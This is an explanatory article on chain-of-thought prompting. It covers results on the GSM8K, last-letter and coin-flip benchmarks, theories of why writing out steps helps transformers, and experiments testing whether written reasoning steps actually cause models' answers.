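Errors in the questions on this scale matter little to the 2022 result, because they affect answers with and without the cue, and the gain on GSM8K was 30 points. They matter much more when models score near the maximum. The models Vendrow and colleagues tested averaged 10.1 errors on the original GSM8K sample and 5.2 after the cleaning, so about half of their apparent mistakes came from the questions and the rest were real. On the 274 cleaned questions, the 24 models made between 1 and 19 errors each. On the cleaned MultiArith, where the cue had raised scores most, no model made more than two errors in 171 questions.

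### GSM8K after 2022

By mid-2024 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, more than twice text-davinci-002's score with the cue. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 95.2% for GPT-4o and 94.9% for o1-preview on the full test set. Vendrow and colleagues reported in early 2025 that some developers had stopped including GSM8K in their model releases because they considered it saturated, meaning that the remaining errors come more from problems with the questions than from the models' limitations. Open models have since reached similar scores, about 93% for Qwen3-8B in Verma's tests and 97% for Qwen3.5-122B in tests by Ariel and colleagues.

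A benchmark can still measure the gain from written steps when scores with those steps have reached the ceiling, because scores for direct answers have not. Qwen3.5-122B scored more than 50 points lower when it answered directly.

Developers moved on to harder benchmarks to measure progress in mathematics. The next was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. When MATH was released, the best model scored 6.2%. By early 2025, top scores were above 90%, according to Vendrow and colleagues. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* lists FrontierMath, a 2024 benchmark of advanced mathematics, among the harder tests now available.

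## How much does it help with last-letter concatenation and coin flips?

With the cue, text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from almost zero to 57.6% on last-letter concatenation and from chance to about 90% on coin flips. The main published gain on coin flips is larger, at 78.6 points, but more than half of it comes from a baseline prompt that scored far below chance.

Researchers call these symbolic reasoning tasks because they consist of simple operations on symbols. They need no knowledge of the world, and anyone can generate new examples of any length.

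### The two puzzles

Wei and colleagues introduced both puzzles in their paper on worked examples. In last-letter concatenation, the task is to join the last letter of each word in a list, in order. For "Nina Omar Ruth Pavel", the answer is "arhl".

In the coin puzzle, a coin starts heads up and several people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. The question is whether it is still heads up. Suppose Nina and Omar each flip the coin, Ruth does not, and Pavel does. The coin goes to tails, back to heads, stays at heads and ends at tails, so the answer is no. Counting the flips gives the same answer, because there are three and an odd number of flips turns the coin over.

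People find both puzzles easy, but a model answering directly has trouble with each for a different reason. In last-letter concatenation, a common name such as Omar may reach the model as a single token, which doesn't show that the name ends in r. The model can learn the spelling only from its training text. It then has to combine the last letters of four names into a string like "arhl", which has probably never appeared in that text. Random guessing would almost never work, since there are about 457,000 possible four-letter answers.

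Tokens are only part of the explanation, though. On an easier version from Wei and colleagues that asks for first letters, GPT-3 got nine out of ten common names right without a chain of thought, even though a token's first letter is no more visible to the model than its last. Initials and alphabetical lists probably give a model much more evidence about how names begin than about how they end.

The coin puzzle is a parity problem, so the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is even or odd. With four turns, there are 16 possible patterns of flipping and not flipping, and exactly half leave the coin heads up. Someone who knows what happened in only three of the turns has no better than a 50% chance of being right, because missing a single flip reverses the answer.

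### The 2022 scores

Kojima and colleagues wrote 500 questions per puzzle, each with four randomly chosen names. They also used two tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. In date understanding, the model has to infer a date from a short description, choosing from up to six options. In tracking shuffled objects, the model reads about three people who swap balls or dance partners and has to work out who ends up with what.

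The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002 in percent, first when it answers directly and then with the cue. It covers answer triggers that name the format and the plain trigger "The answer is". Answers to the last-letter puzzle have no fixed format, so the table lists only the plain trigger for it.

| Task | Questions | Guessing | Trigger naming the format | Gain | Plain trigger | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
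| Last letters, four words | 500 | about 0 | – | – | 0.2 → 57.6 | +57.4 |
| Coin flip, four turns | 500 | 50 | 12.8 → 91.4 | +78.6 | 53.8 → 87.8 | +34.0 |
| Date understanding | 369 | about 17 | 49.3 → 67.5 | +18.2 | 33.6 → 61.8 | +28.2 |
| Shuffled objects | 750 | 33 | 31.3 → 52.4 | +21.1 | 29.7 → 52.9 | +23.2 |

The clearest gain was on last-letter concatenation, where the model got one of 500 questions right when it answered directly and 288 right with the chain-of-thought cue.

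The coin-flip baseline of 12.8% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because many replies contained no usable "yes" or "no". A reply such as "heads up" would count as wrong even when it was true. If the model guessed whenever it wrote "yes" or "no", a score of 12.8% would mean that only about a quarter of its replies contained either word. Direct answers on StrategyQA, the other yes-or-no benchmark, also scored below chance, likely for the same reason. The appendix lists the triggers and the rule for finding a "yes" or "no", but does not explain the low score.

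With the plain trigger, direct answers scored 53.8%, about what guessing would give. The cue therefore adds 34 points on coin flips, or about 38 if each method gets its better trigger. The other 41 points or so of the published gain come from the baseline's weaker trigger. The cue still works very well here, taking the model from guessing to being right about nine times in ten.

On shuffled objects, direct answers were also no better than guessing. Like the coin puzzle, this task requires the model to keep track of a changing state. On date understanding, direct answers were already well above chance. The gain there rose from 18.2 points to 28.2 with the plain trigger, mostly because the direct answers got worse, whereas on coin flips the plain trigger reduced the gain.

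### What went wrong in the chains

The sample answers that Kojima and colleagues print suggest that the model could usually do the individual operations but lost track of the results. Asked for the last letters of "Lamont Frederick Lance Esperanza", it correctly listed t, k, e and a, but joined them as "tkaea". In a coin problem, it correctly wrote that the coin was heads up again after Caroline and Demetrius both flipped it. Fidel did not flip it, but the model wrote that the coin "remains tails up". It handled the last flip correctly from that wrong state and so gave the wrong answer.

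The same thing happened with dance partners. After two correct swaps, the model gave Claire the partner Alice had at that point, and ended with Alice dancing with Sam instead of Helga. The sample error on dates is a misreading. In the question, a deadline of June 1 was two days away, and the model had to give the date 24 hours later. The model added a day to the deadline and answered June 2, but the present day was May 30, so the correct answer was May 31.

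### Longer puzzles

Puzzles with four names or four turns are short. Wei and colleagues had already tried modestly longer puzzles, giving the model worked examples with two steps and testing it on three and four. With a chain of thought, Google's largest PaLM solved nearly all the two-step puzzles. On coin flips, it also did so with ordinary few-shot prompting, so a large enough model could handle two turns directly. On the longer puzzles, ordinary few-shot prompting failed, while the chain of thought still worked, though less accurately than on two steps. Wei and colleagues took this as evidence that chains of thought help models generalize to longer inputs.

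Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested that claim on much longer problems. Their main experiment used planning problems with toy blocks, but they also built longer versions of the two puzzles and a third set of problems in single-digit arithmetic, such as 3/(9−(5+(1))) = 1. They kept only expressions in which every intermediate result is between 1 and 9, so that no step needs difficult arithmetic. They wanted long problems because only about 10% of GSM8K questions need more than five steps.

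They wrote 40 problems for each length and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over all lengths.

| Puzzle | Lengths | Problems | Direct answer | With the cue | Gain | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1–28 turns | 1,120 | 56.38 | 95.71 | +39.33 | 98.89 |
| Last letters | 1–20 words | 800 | 10.00 | 52.54 | +42.54 | 51.06 |
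| Single-digit arithmetic | 1–29 operations | 1,160 | 24.13 | 56.12 | +31.99 | 50.43 |

The gains are large, and on two of the three puzzles the cue did slightly better than worked examples. But the scores, with and without the cue, are averages over problem lengths, so they can hide a sharp drop in accuracy on longer problems. A model that solved every one-word and two-word problem and nothing longer would score exactly 10% on last letters. A model that solved coin puzzles of up to four turns and guessed on the rest would score 57%, close to the score without the cue. With the cue, the model scored 95.71% on coin flips, which means about 48 wrong answers in 1,120, so it can hardly have been guessing at more than two of the 28 lengths. But its 52.54% on last letters could combine near-perfect scores on short lists with near-zero scores on long ones.

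Stechly and colleagues plotted accuracy against problem length only for prompts with worked examples. On coin flips, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes up to four turns and a few after that, and its accuracy first dropped below 90% at 31 turns. On last letters and arithmetic, the advantage of worked examples over direct answers shrank quickly as the problems grew, until the two were about equal. Because the cue and the worked examples were about as accurate on average, accuracy with the cue probably changes with length in much the same way, though they did not show this.

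Accuracy on coin flips may have held up because the examples show a shortcut. The worked example by Wei and colleagues names the person who flipped the coin, counts one flip, and concludes that an odd number of flips leaves it tails up. With this method, the model can list and count the people who flipped, about half the names on average, instead of updating the coin's state at every turn.

On long last-letter problems, the answers with a chain of thought were wrong, but they needed fewer single-character edits to correct than direct answers did. They contained the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the chain changes the style of the output and does not teach a procedure. Another reading is that the model could look up the letters but lost its place in the list, as also happened with "tkaea".

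Accuracy with worked examples also fell to about half the last-letter score when the puzzle asked for the last vowel of each word (27%), or for the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second, and so on (26%). Stechly and colleagues did not test the cue on these variants, but they did test it on an arithmetic prompt that mentioned that every intermediate answer is a single digit. That hint raised the accuracy of direct answers from 24.13% to 45.60% but lowered accuracy with the cue from 56.12% to 42.76%, so the cue's 32-point gain became a loss of almost three points. It is unclear why a true hint would hurt the written reasoning.

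### Do small errors add up?

The usual explanation for failure on long problems is compounding error. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never cancel, it solves a problem of n steps with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At 98% accuracy per step, it solves 85% of 8-step problems, 67% of 20-step problems and 55% of 30-step problems. By the same formula, text-davinci-002's score of 57.6% on four words corresponds to about 87% accuracy per word.

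Coin flips are more forgiving, because two mistakes can cancel. If the model wrongly reverses the coin, or fails to reverse it, with probability e at each turn, the chance of a correct final answer is

(1 + (1 − 2e)<sup>n</sup>) / 2

For long puzzles, the accuracy predicted by the formula approaches 50%, the level of guessing, instead of zero. With e at 2%, it is 86% after 8 turns and 65% after 30. To score 90% at 30 turns, as GPT-4-Turbo did, a model can make only about four such mistakes per thousand turns.

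*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) applies a similar model to counting items in long texts and compares it with a model for direct answers, in which a count is a noisy estimate whose typical error grows in proportion to the number of items. If that error is a tenth of the count, the rounded estimate is right 79% of the time for 4 items and 38% of the time for 10. A chain whose steps are each 98% reliable would be right 92% and 82% of the time. With these made-up figures, writing out the steps raises accuracy by 13 percentage points for 4 items and about 43 for 10, even though the chain's accuracy falls as the count grows.

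In that paper's model of the chain, the chance of failing a step also depends on the length of the text. The paper notes that a good fit does not show that the steps fail independently or explain why looking things up gets harder in longer texts.

Stechly and colleagues reject compounding errors as the explanation for failures on their arithmetic problems. There are 118 ways to combine two single-digit numbers and get a result from 1 to 9: 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions. All five models they tested, including GPT-4-Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, got all 118 right. Since chain-of-thought prompting still failed on long problems, they argue that the model had not learned the procedure from the examples.

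This rules out mistakes in the arithmetic itself, but each step in the worked examples also requires the model to write out the whole remaining expression after simplifying the innermost pair of brackets. The model has to write about 10 numbers this way for an expression with 4 operations, and about 435 for one with 29. If it miscopied one number in a thousand, it would still solve 99% of the 4-operation problems but only 65% of the 29-operation ones. A model can therefore score 100% on every isolated step and still lose accuracy through copying errors.

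Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for where long chains first go wrong. They defined eight kinds of mistake for the coin puzzle, such as naming the wrong person, misreporting whether someone flipped the coin, and updating the coin's state incorrectly. In puzzles with 50 turns, 78.6% of the errors were naming the wrong person. The model had lost its place in the list, a failure that wouldn't show up in a test of single steps.

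They also found that these few kinds of error became more common as the problems got longer, while the others stayed roughly constant. This counts against the simplest compounding account, in which the error rate is the same at every length, but is compatible with a version in which p falls as n grows.

### Newer models on long puzzles

Li and colleagues tested four small open models on long puzzles, with worked examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, and each column combines puzzles of different lengths. The sums add and subtract numbers from 1 to 99.

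| Model | Coin flips, 10–50 turns | Last letters, 2–10 words | Sums of 10–50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 51.2 | 53.1 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B (Meta) | 70.0 | 81.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 48.3 | 11.7 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 98.7 | 67.5 | 92.7 |

On coin flips, two of the models did no better than guessing, but Qwen3-8B solved nearly all the puzzles. Li and colleagues ran it without its long reasoning mode, so it wrote ordinary reasoning steps. They suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning may explain the improvement, but they did not test this. In this one small model, the collapse on long problems has thus largely disappeared for coin flips and sums, but not for last letters, where the older LLaMA3-8B beat it by 13.5 points on lists of at most ten words.

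In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that models needed about 100 billion parameters to solve these puzzles, as they did for word problems, even when the examples spelled out the whole solution. But Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, handles puzzles more than ten times as long, so training evidently matters as much as size.

Li and colleagues found further evidence that models can have the skill and still fail. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that pick out information from earlier tokens. When a model was about to write a wrong token, some heads favored that token while others favored the right one. Switching off a single head that favored the wrong token often led the model to write the right one instead.

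They turned this into a method that switches off heads whenever the model is unsure of the next token. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 60.4% on coin flips and from 11.7% to 16.2% on last letters. When they supplied the exact positions of the errors, which no user would know in practice, accuracy reached 81.2% on coin flips but only 23.0% on last letters. The model could therefore usually produce the right step on coin flips, which is evidence against the view that it never learned that procedure.

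All four models are small, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which larger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini, also lost accuracy on problems that required more steps. The developers of these models have since released much stronger ones.

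## Why does writing out the steps raise accuracy?

The cue can raise accuracy only if it makes the model write out steps and those steps lead to better answers. Researchers have a better understanding of why the steps help than of why a single sentence is enough to produce them.

### Each token gets a fixed amount of computation

As Nye and colleagues argued, a model that answers directly does the same amount of computation however hard the problem is. This follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, PaLM and nearly all later language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes every position in the text at the same time. A longer question therefore adds parallel computation, but no extra layers for calculations that must happen one after another.

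To answer the baker's problem directly, the model has to multiply 4 by 12 in its earlier layers and subtract 29 from the result in its later ones. If it writes "48" first, it can use a whole pass for the multiplication, and the next pass starts with 48 already in the text. Each token it writes adds another pass, so a model with 50 layers that writes 290 tokens runs through 14,500 layers in sequence, although many of those tokens are ordinary words that add little to the calculation.

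*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes writing out the steps as increasing the model's "effective depth" in proportion to the length of the chain. The written text also serves as memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) points out that a model can use each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, which it reads back and updates. In the coin puzzle, that state is whether the coin shows heads or tails.

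### What the theorems prove

Both papers use circuit complexity, a branch of computer science that sorts problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve with a depth that stays the same for all input lengths and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

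Merrill and Sabharwal had previously shown that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. Their result assumes a fixed number of layers, a size that grows no faster than a power of the input length, and "log precision", meaning the number of bits in each stored number grows only with the logarithm of that length.

Feng and colleagues applied this limit to arithmetic expressions with brackets, much like the single-digit expressions that Stechly and colleagues used. They kept the numbers small by working modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, (3 + 5) × 4 becomes 1 × 4 = 4, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. They proved that for any fixed number of layers and any such limit on width, there is an expression length at which no log-precision transformer can answer every expression directly. They proved the same for systems of linear equations.

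The proof assumes that TC<sup>0</sup> is strictly smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, a class of problems solved by circuits with two-input gates whose depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

A small transformer can solve some math problems if it writes out the steps. Feng and colleagues constructed one with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width that writes out a correct solution to an arithmetic expression of any length. Four layers are enough for linear equations. Feng and colleagues also trained transformers on these two tasks and two others. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and handled longer inputs than those in their training data.

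Merrill and Sabharwal asked how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps. The table gives their results for an input of length n.

| Steps written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with memory that grows like log n |
| About n | Also any task that a finite-state machine can do |
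| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state, one of a fixed number. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where log n steps would help with an input of length n, so a chain has to grow roughly in proportion to the input to add much. Their proofs that longer chains help also assume idealized attention and a slightly modified transformer.

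In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed, closer to practice, that a transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits however long the input is. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, intuitively because it can write down the output of one gate at each step.

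Researchers have trained transformers on tasks that seem to need serial work, such as combining a series of permutations or squaring a number repeatedly. Models that wrote out the steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers, while those that didn't needed a very large number of layers or failed completely.

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, and they do not show that training finds those parameters. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they give no length at which a particular model will start to fail. A large model may well have enough layers to solve a GSM8K problem, which takes two to eight steps, without writing the steps out.

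### Why the theorems do not explain the coin flips

The coin puzzle is a two-state finite-state machine that shallow circuits can handle. The coin ends up tails when the number of flips is odd. With some constant inputs added, a MAJORITY gate can test whether there were at least k flips. The number of flips is odd exactly when, for some odd k, there were at least k flips but not at least k + 1. With four turns, that means at least one flip but not two, or at least three but not four. A circuit can run all the threshold tests at once and combine the results, so its depth does not grow with the number of turns. Parity is therefore in TC<sup>0</sup>, and the log-precision theorem does not rule out a direct answer.

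The fixed-precision limit is stricter, because a classical result shows that AC<sup>0</sup> circuits cannot compute parity on long inputs. But Li and colleagues found that a single-layer transformer could learn parity in practice. With four turns, neither limit matters, because a network could store the answer to each of the 16 patterns of flips.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) concludes instead that transformers provably cannot compute parity at any scale. It cites a 2020 proof by Hahn, which applies to a restricted form of attention and extends to ordinary attention only under extra assumptions. The one-layer model that learned parity is a reason not to apply the proof to transformers in general. The 2026 paper also reports that written steps help only on benchmarks whose problems are hard to solve in parallel, and not on those in TC<sup>0</sup>. Coin flips are a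 counterexample, since GPT-4-Turbo gained 39 points on them with the cue.

The guessing by text-davinci-002 on four-turn puzzles therefore reflects what the model had learned, not a limit on what transformers can compute. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer an explanation based on the training data. They argue that people mostly write about things that are closely related, so a model sees many short links between facts and few of the long-range combinations that a question may ask about. For instance, a text may give the region a town is in, and another text may describe that region's climate, while no text describes the climate of the town. The model can still connect the two by going through the region:

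p(climate | town) = Σ<sub>region</sub> p(climate | region) · p(region | town)

"Why think step by step? Reasoning emerges from the locality of experience" (Prystawski et al., 2023) describes small transformers trained on artificial data in which each sample showed only a few variables from a larger network. When two variables had never appeared together in training, the models inferred one from the other more accurately if they first generated the variables in between. These intermediate steps helped only when each training sample consisted of variables close to each other in the network.

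By analogy, a model will often have read that flipping a coin that shows heads gives tails, but hardly ever the outcome of a particular series of flips by Nina, Omar, Ruth and Pavel. Writing the steps breaks the puzzle into familiar pieces. This explanation also fits short word problems, where the model's number of layers may not be what limits it. But the evidence comes only from small models and artificial data.

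### Planning and execution

If writing out the steps helps mainly by recording intermediate results, it should help a model carry out a calculation more than it helps the model decide which calculation to do. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* by having a model translate each problem into a formal plan, which for arithmetic was a short Python program. For the baker's problem, the plan would define the number of rolls as 4 × 12 and the remainder as that number minus 29, without computing 48 or 19.

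They then compared five ways to reach an answer. The model answered directly, reasoned in ordinary text, wrote a plan and answered without working through it, wrote a plan and worked through it step by step, or wrote a plan that a computer carried out. The computer used Python for arithmetic and Z3, an automated theorem prover, for logic. The table shows accuracy, in percent, averaged over four models: Mistral 7B, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o Mini.

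| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Plan, then direct answer | Plan, then written steps | Plan, then computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.1 | 83.2 | 27.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8.1 | 38.2 | 10.4 | 38.1 | 60.1 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44.1 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44.0 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 69.7 |
| FOLIO | 62.3 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 58.9 |

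GSM8K-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO are sets of logic problems in ordinary language. The deductive problems require working out what follows from given rules, and the abductive ones require finding what would explain a given outcome.

On GSM8K, having a plan raised accuracy by less than two points when the model had to answer immediately. Working through the same plan in writing raised it by another 50 points. The models could set up these problems but could not do the arithmetic without writing down the intermediate numbers.

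The plan mattered more in logic, where it gave about half of the gain from a full chain of thought on the deductive ContextHub problems and all of it on the abductive ones. These averages are fragile because one small model accounts for most of the improvement in each set, but they still suggest that the finding about execution applies most clearly to arithmetic.

Computers carried out the plans better than the models did when execution was hard. On GSM8K-Hard, all four models scored 18 to 26 points higher with Python than with a chain of thought. On ordinary GSM8K, only Mistral 7B did better with Python, probably because the other models could already handle the smaller numbers. On FOLIO, no model did better with the solver. Between 17% and 47% of the models' formal specifications failed to run, and Sprague and colleagues used random guesses in place of the missing answers.

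A chain of thought has been described as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. The description suits arithmetic well, since a chain can't fail to run because of a syntax error, as a solver's input can, but it is prone to mistakes with large numbers.

Every prompt in this experiment contained worked examples, so the experiment did not test the cue itself. In the paper's other tests, prompts with and without examples gave similar results.

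### Why one sentence is enough

Theorems about written steps take the steps as given, and Feng and colleagues explicitly leave aside which prompts trigger them. The usual explanation is that the cue selects a way of responding that the model has already learned from its training text. A phrase such as "Let's think step by step" tends to come before a worked explanation, while "The answer is" tends to come before an answer, so a model that predicts likely text will continue each accordingly. This extends Reynolds and McDonell's argument that prompts mostly direct a model to abilities it already has.

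If this is right, a model should sometimes reason in writing without any cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) found that it does. They started replies with each of the most probable first tokens, not only the top one, and let the model continue greedily. One of their questions is how many apples two people have in total if one has 3 and the other has 2 more than the first. The most probable reply was "5 apples", but in a reply that began with a less likely word, the model worked out that the second person had 5 and reached the correct total of 8.

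They also found a way to pick out the better replies. A model tends to be more certain of its final answer after it has reasoned in writing. They measured this as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

Δ = (1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> [p(first choice at t) − p(second choice at t)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. Choosing the reply with the largest gap raised accuracy on arithmetic well above greedy decoding, without a cue or examples. This is strong evidence that pretrained models already contain step-by-step answers and that the cue makes them more likely. The method did less well on artificial puzzles that take more than a step or two, which are rarer in ordinary text. On such puzzles, worked examples may be teaching the model to do something it would not otherwise do.

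Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Hopfieldian View-based Interpretation for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the effect of the cue inside the model. They treat it as a stimulus that activates concepts the model learned in pretraining, such as "careful reasoning". In their equation, the probability of a response r to a prompt p is an average over concepts c:

p(r | p) = ∫ p(r | c, p) · p(c | p) dc

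One explanation is that the cue changes how much weight the model gives each concept. An equation for this would fit any prompt, so it is not evidence in itself. To test the idea, researchers recorded the model's internal activity for contrasting prompts, such as one with the cue and one without it, and calculated the main direction in which the activity differed. They used this direction to flag doubtful sentences in a solution, and also added it to the model's activity as it answered. They report that this can steer a model towards a correct line of reasoning. The result supports the idea that the cue activates something already in the model, but not any particular account of how it got there.

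Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, measured how closely each model's text followed a template of taking quantities from the question, applying an operation, getting a new quantity and stating the answer. On GSM8K, prompts that produced text closer to this template also produced higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the model. The correlation was not statistically significant for one of the five models. The prompts included four worked examples, so these results bear only indirectly on the zero-shot cue.

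Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from a coherent structure, not from the logical correctness of each step. The correlation between template use and accuracy only weakly supports this, because they varied the structure by borrowing prompts from other tasks, including one about sports, and a prompt that is wrong for arithmetic could lower both. The template also includes the new quantity, so text that follows it contains the intermediate results that the serial-computation account depends on.

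They also found that models spread their probability over fewer tokens after a chain of thought, which agrees with Wang and Zhou's finding about certainty. Written reasoning activated fewer neurons on questions with open-ended answers and more on questions with a fixed set of options.

### Do the written steps cause the answer?

The model's input includes the question as well as its own steps, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the steps produced it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of what AI reasoning is as "far from settled". Researchers have tested the link between the steps and the answer by removing steps, damaging them, and measuring how much each one changes the outcome.

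In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a model write out its steps, replaced the steps with text that did not depend on their content, such as meaningless filler tokens or a restatement of the question, and then asked for the answer. Filler gives the model more positions to work on in parallel, but no token carries a new result from one pass to the next. He and colleagues proved that after such a replacement, a model can do no better than the best shallow circuit, however it was trained. They call this limit the task's ceiling.

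Their theorem is stronger than the earlier ones in that it caps average accuracy over all inputs, which limits the score on a benchmark. Feng and colleagues showed only that a direct answer must fail on some expressions, which could be very rare.

He and colleagues tested the serial-computation account by having small transformers find the combined result of a series of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 known as A<sub>5</sub>. For long series, shallow circuits can do no better than guessing, which gives the right answer one time in 60. Transformers that had learned to write down the result after each rearrangement solved series of every tested length, from 8 to 128. Erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to the level of guessing. Models trained without a chain did well only on short series, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers, as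 the account predicts.

Erasing the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not lower accuracy, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. The order of the steps therefore matters while the model is writing them, but much less when it uses them to give the final answer.

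Nobody knows the ceilings of MATH-500 and AIME, so these drops do not confirm the theorem as directly as the artificial task does. The model may also be reading the answer from chains that already state it. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. Even so, the drops are much too large for the chains to have no effect on the model's answers.

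He and colleagues cite 2024 work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens reproduced some of the gains from a chain of thought. The two results are compatible because extra parallel computation can help on some tasks but cannot replace serial computation on others.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models GSM8K problems with partly written solutions to finish. In one version the partial solution was correct, and in another it contained a false calculation, such as 42 + 14 = 54. The table gives percent accuracy on 100 problems.

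| Model | Correct steps | One false calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | −35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 | −25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | 96.4 | 78.4 | −18.0 |

The small models mostly carried the error forward. In the problem with the false sum, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of the total. GPT-4o mini used the false total of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. The written step clearly caused the wrong answer, since the question contained everything needed to answer correctly.

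Gemini 3 Flash handled a similar problem differently. The partial solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, and the model called this a typo, recalculated 33 and finished correctly. Its answer still depended on a written step, but on its own recalculation instead of the step the researchers supplied, so this example does not show that strong models ignore their steps.

Other kinds of damage lowered accuracy less. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points, and attributing a false equation to the problem's author lowered it by 2.8. Removing some steps and ending with "Therefore, the answer is:" lowered it by 2.2 points, but this was a mild test because models could fill in the missing steps before answering, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Changing units partway, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, but many of the questions did not state which unit the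 answer should use.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, left the chains intact and measured how much each step mattered. At every step, they let the model finish its answer 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The difference in how often it reached its original answer is the step's importance, which they call its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

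V(s) is the chance of reaching the final answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two nearly identical sentences wondering whether it had made a mistake. The first did not change its chance of reaching the final answer, but the second led it to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues found that few reasoning steps were consequential, meaning that they changed the odds by more than ten percentage points. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 180 mathematics problems, and only about 2% of the smallest model's steps met that threshold. Responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems did so less often.

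Du and colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to be on course for the right answer from the first step, with 39% of responses from the largest model and 25% from the smallest. They interpret these as problems that the model has effectively solved before its response begins. That goes too far, because they estimated the odds by letting the model write the rest of its reasoning. High odds at the start mean that the model will reliably work its way to the answer, but it may still be unable to give that answer directly.

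A step can be necessary even if its measured importance is zero, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model solving the juggler's problem writes "there are 8 golf balls" every time. Its chance of answering 4 is then the same just before and just after that sentence, so the sentence has an advantage of zero. Yet when GPT-3 had to answer without writing the sentence, it answered 8.

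## Do the wording of the cue and worked examples matter?

The wording of the cue mattered a great deal with the models of 2022, because some wordings made them write out steps and others did not. Wordings that do bring out steps differ less in their effect, especially on models trained to follow instructions. Eight worked examples beat the cue by 8 to 14 points on text-davinci-002, but on recent open models, adding examples to the cue barely improves results in mathematics.

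### Sixteen sentences on MultiArith

Kojima and colleagues tested 16 sentences as the cue on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. They grouped the sentences by whether they encourage reasoning, misdirect it or have nothing to do with it.

| Sentence | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Encouraging | 78.7 |
| First, | Encouraging | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | Encouraging | 74.5 |
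| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Encouraging | 72.2 |
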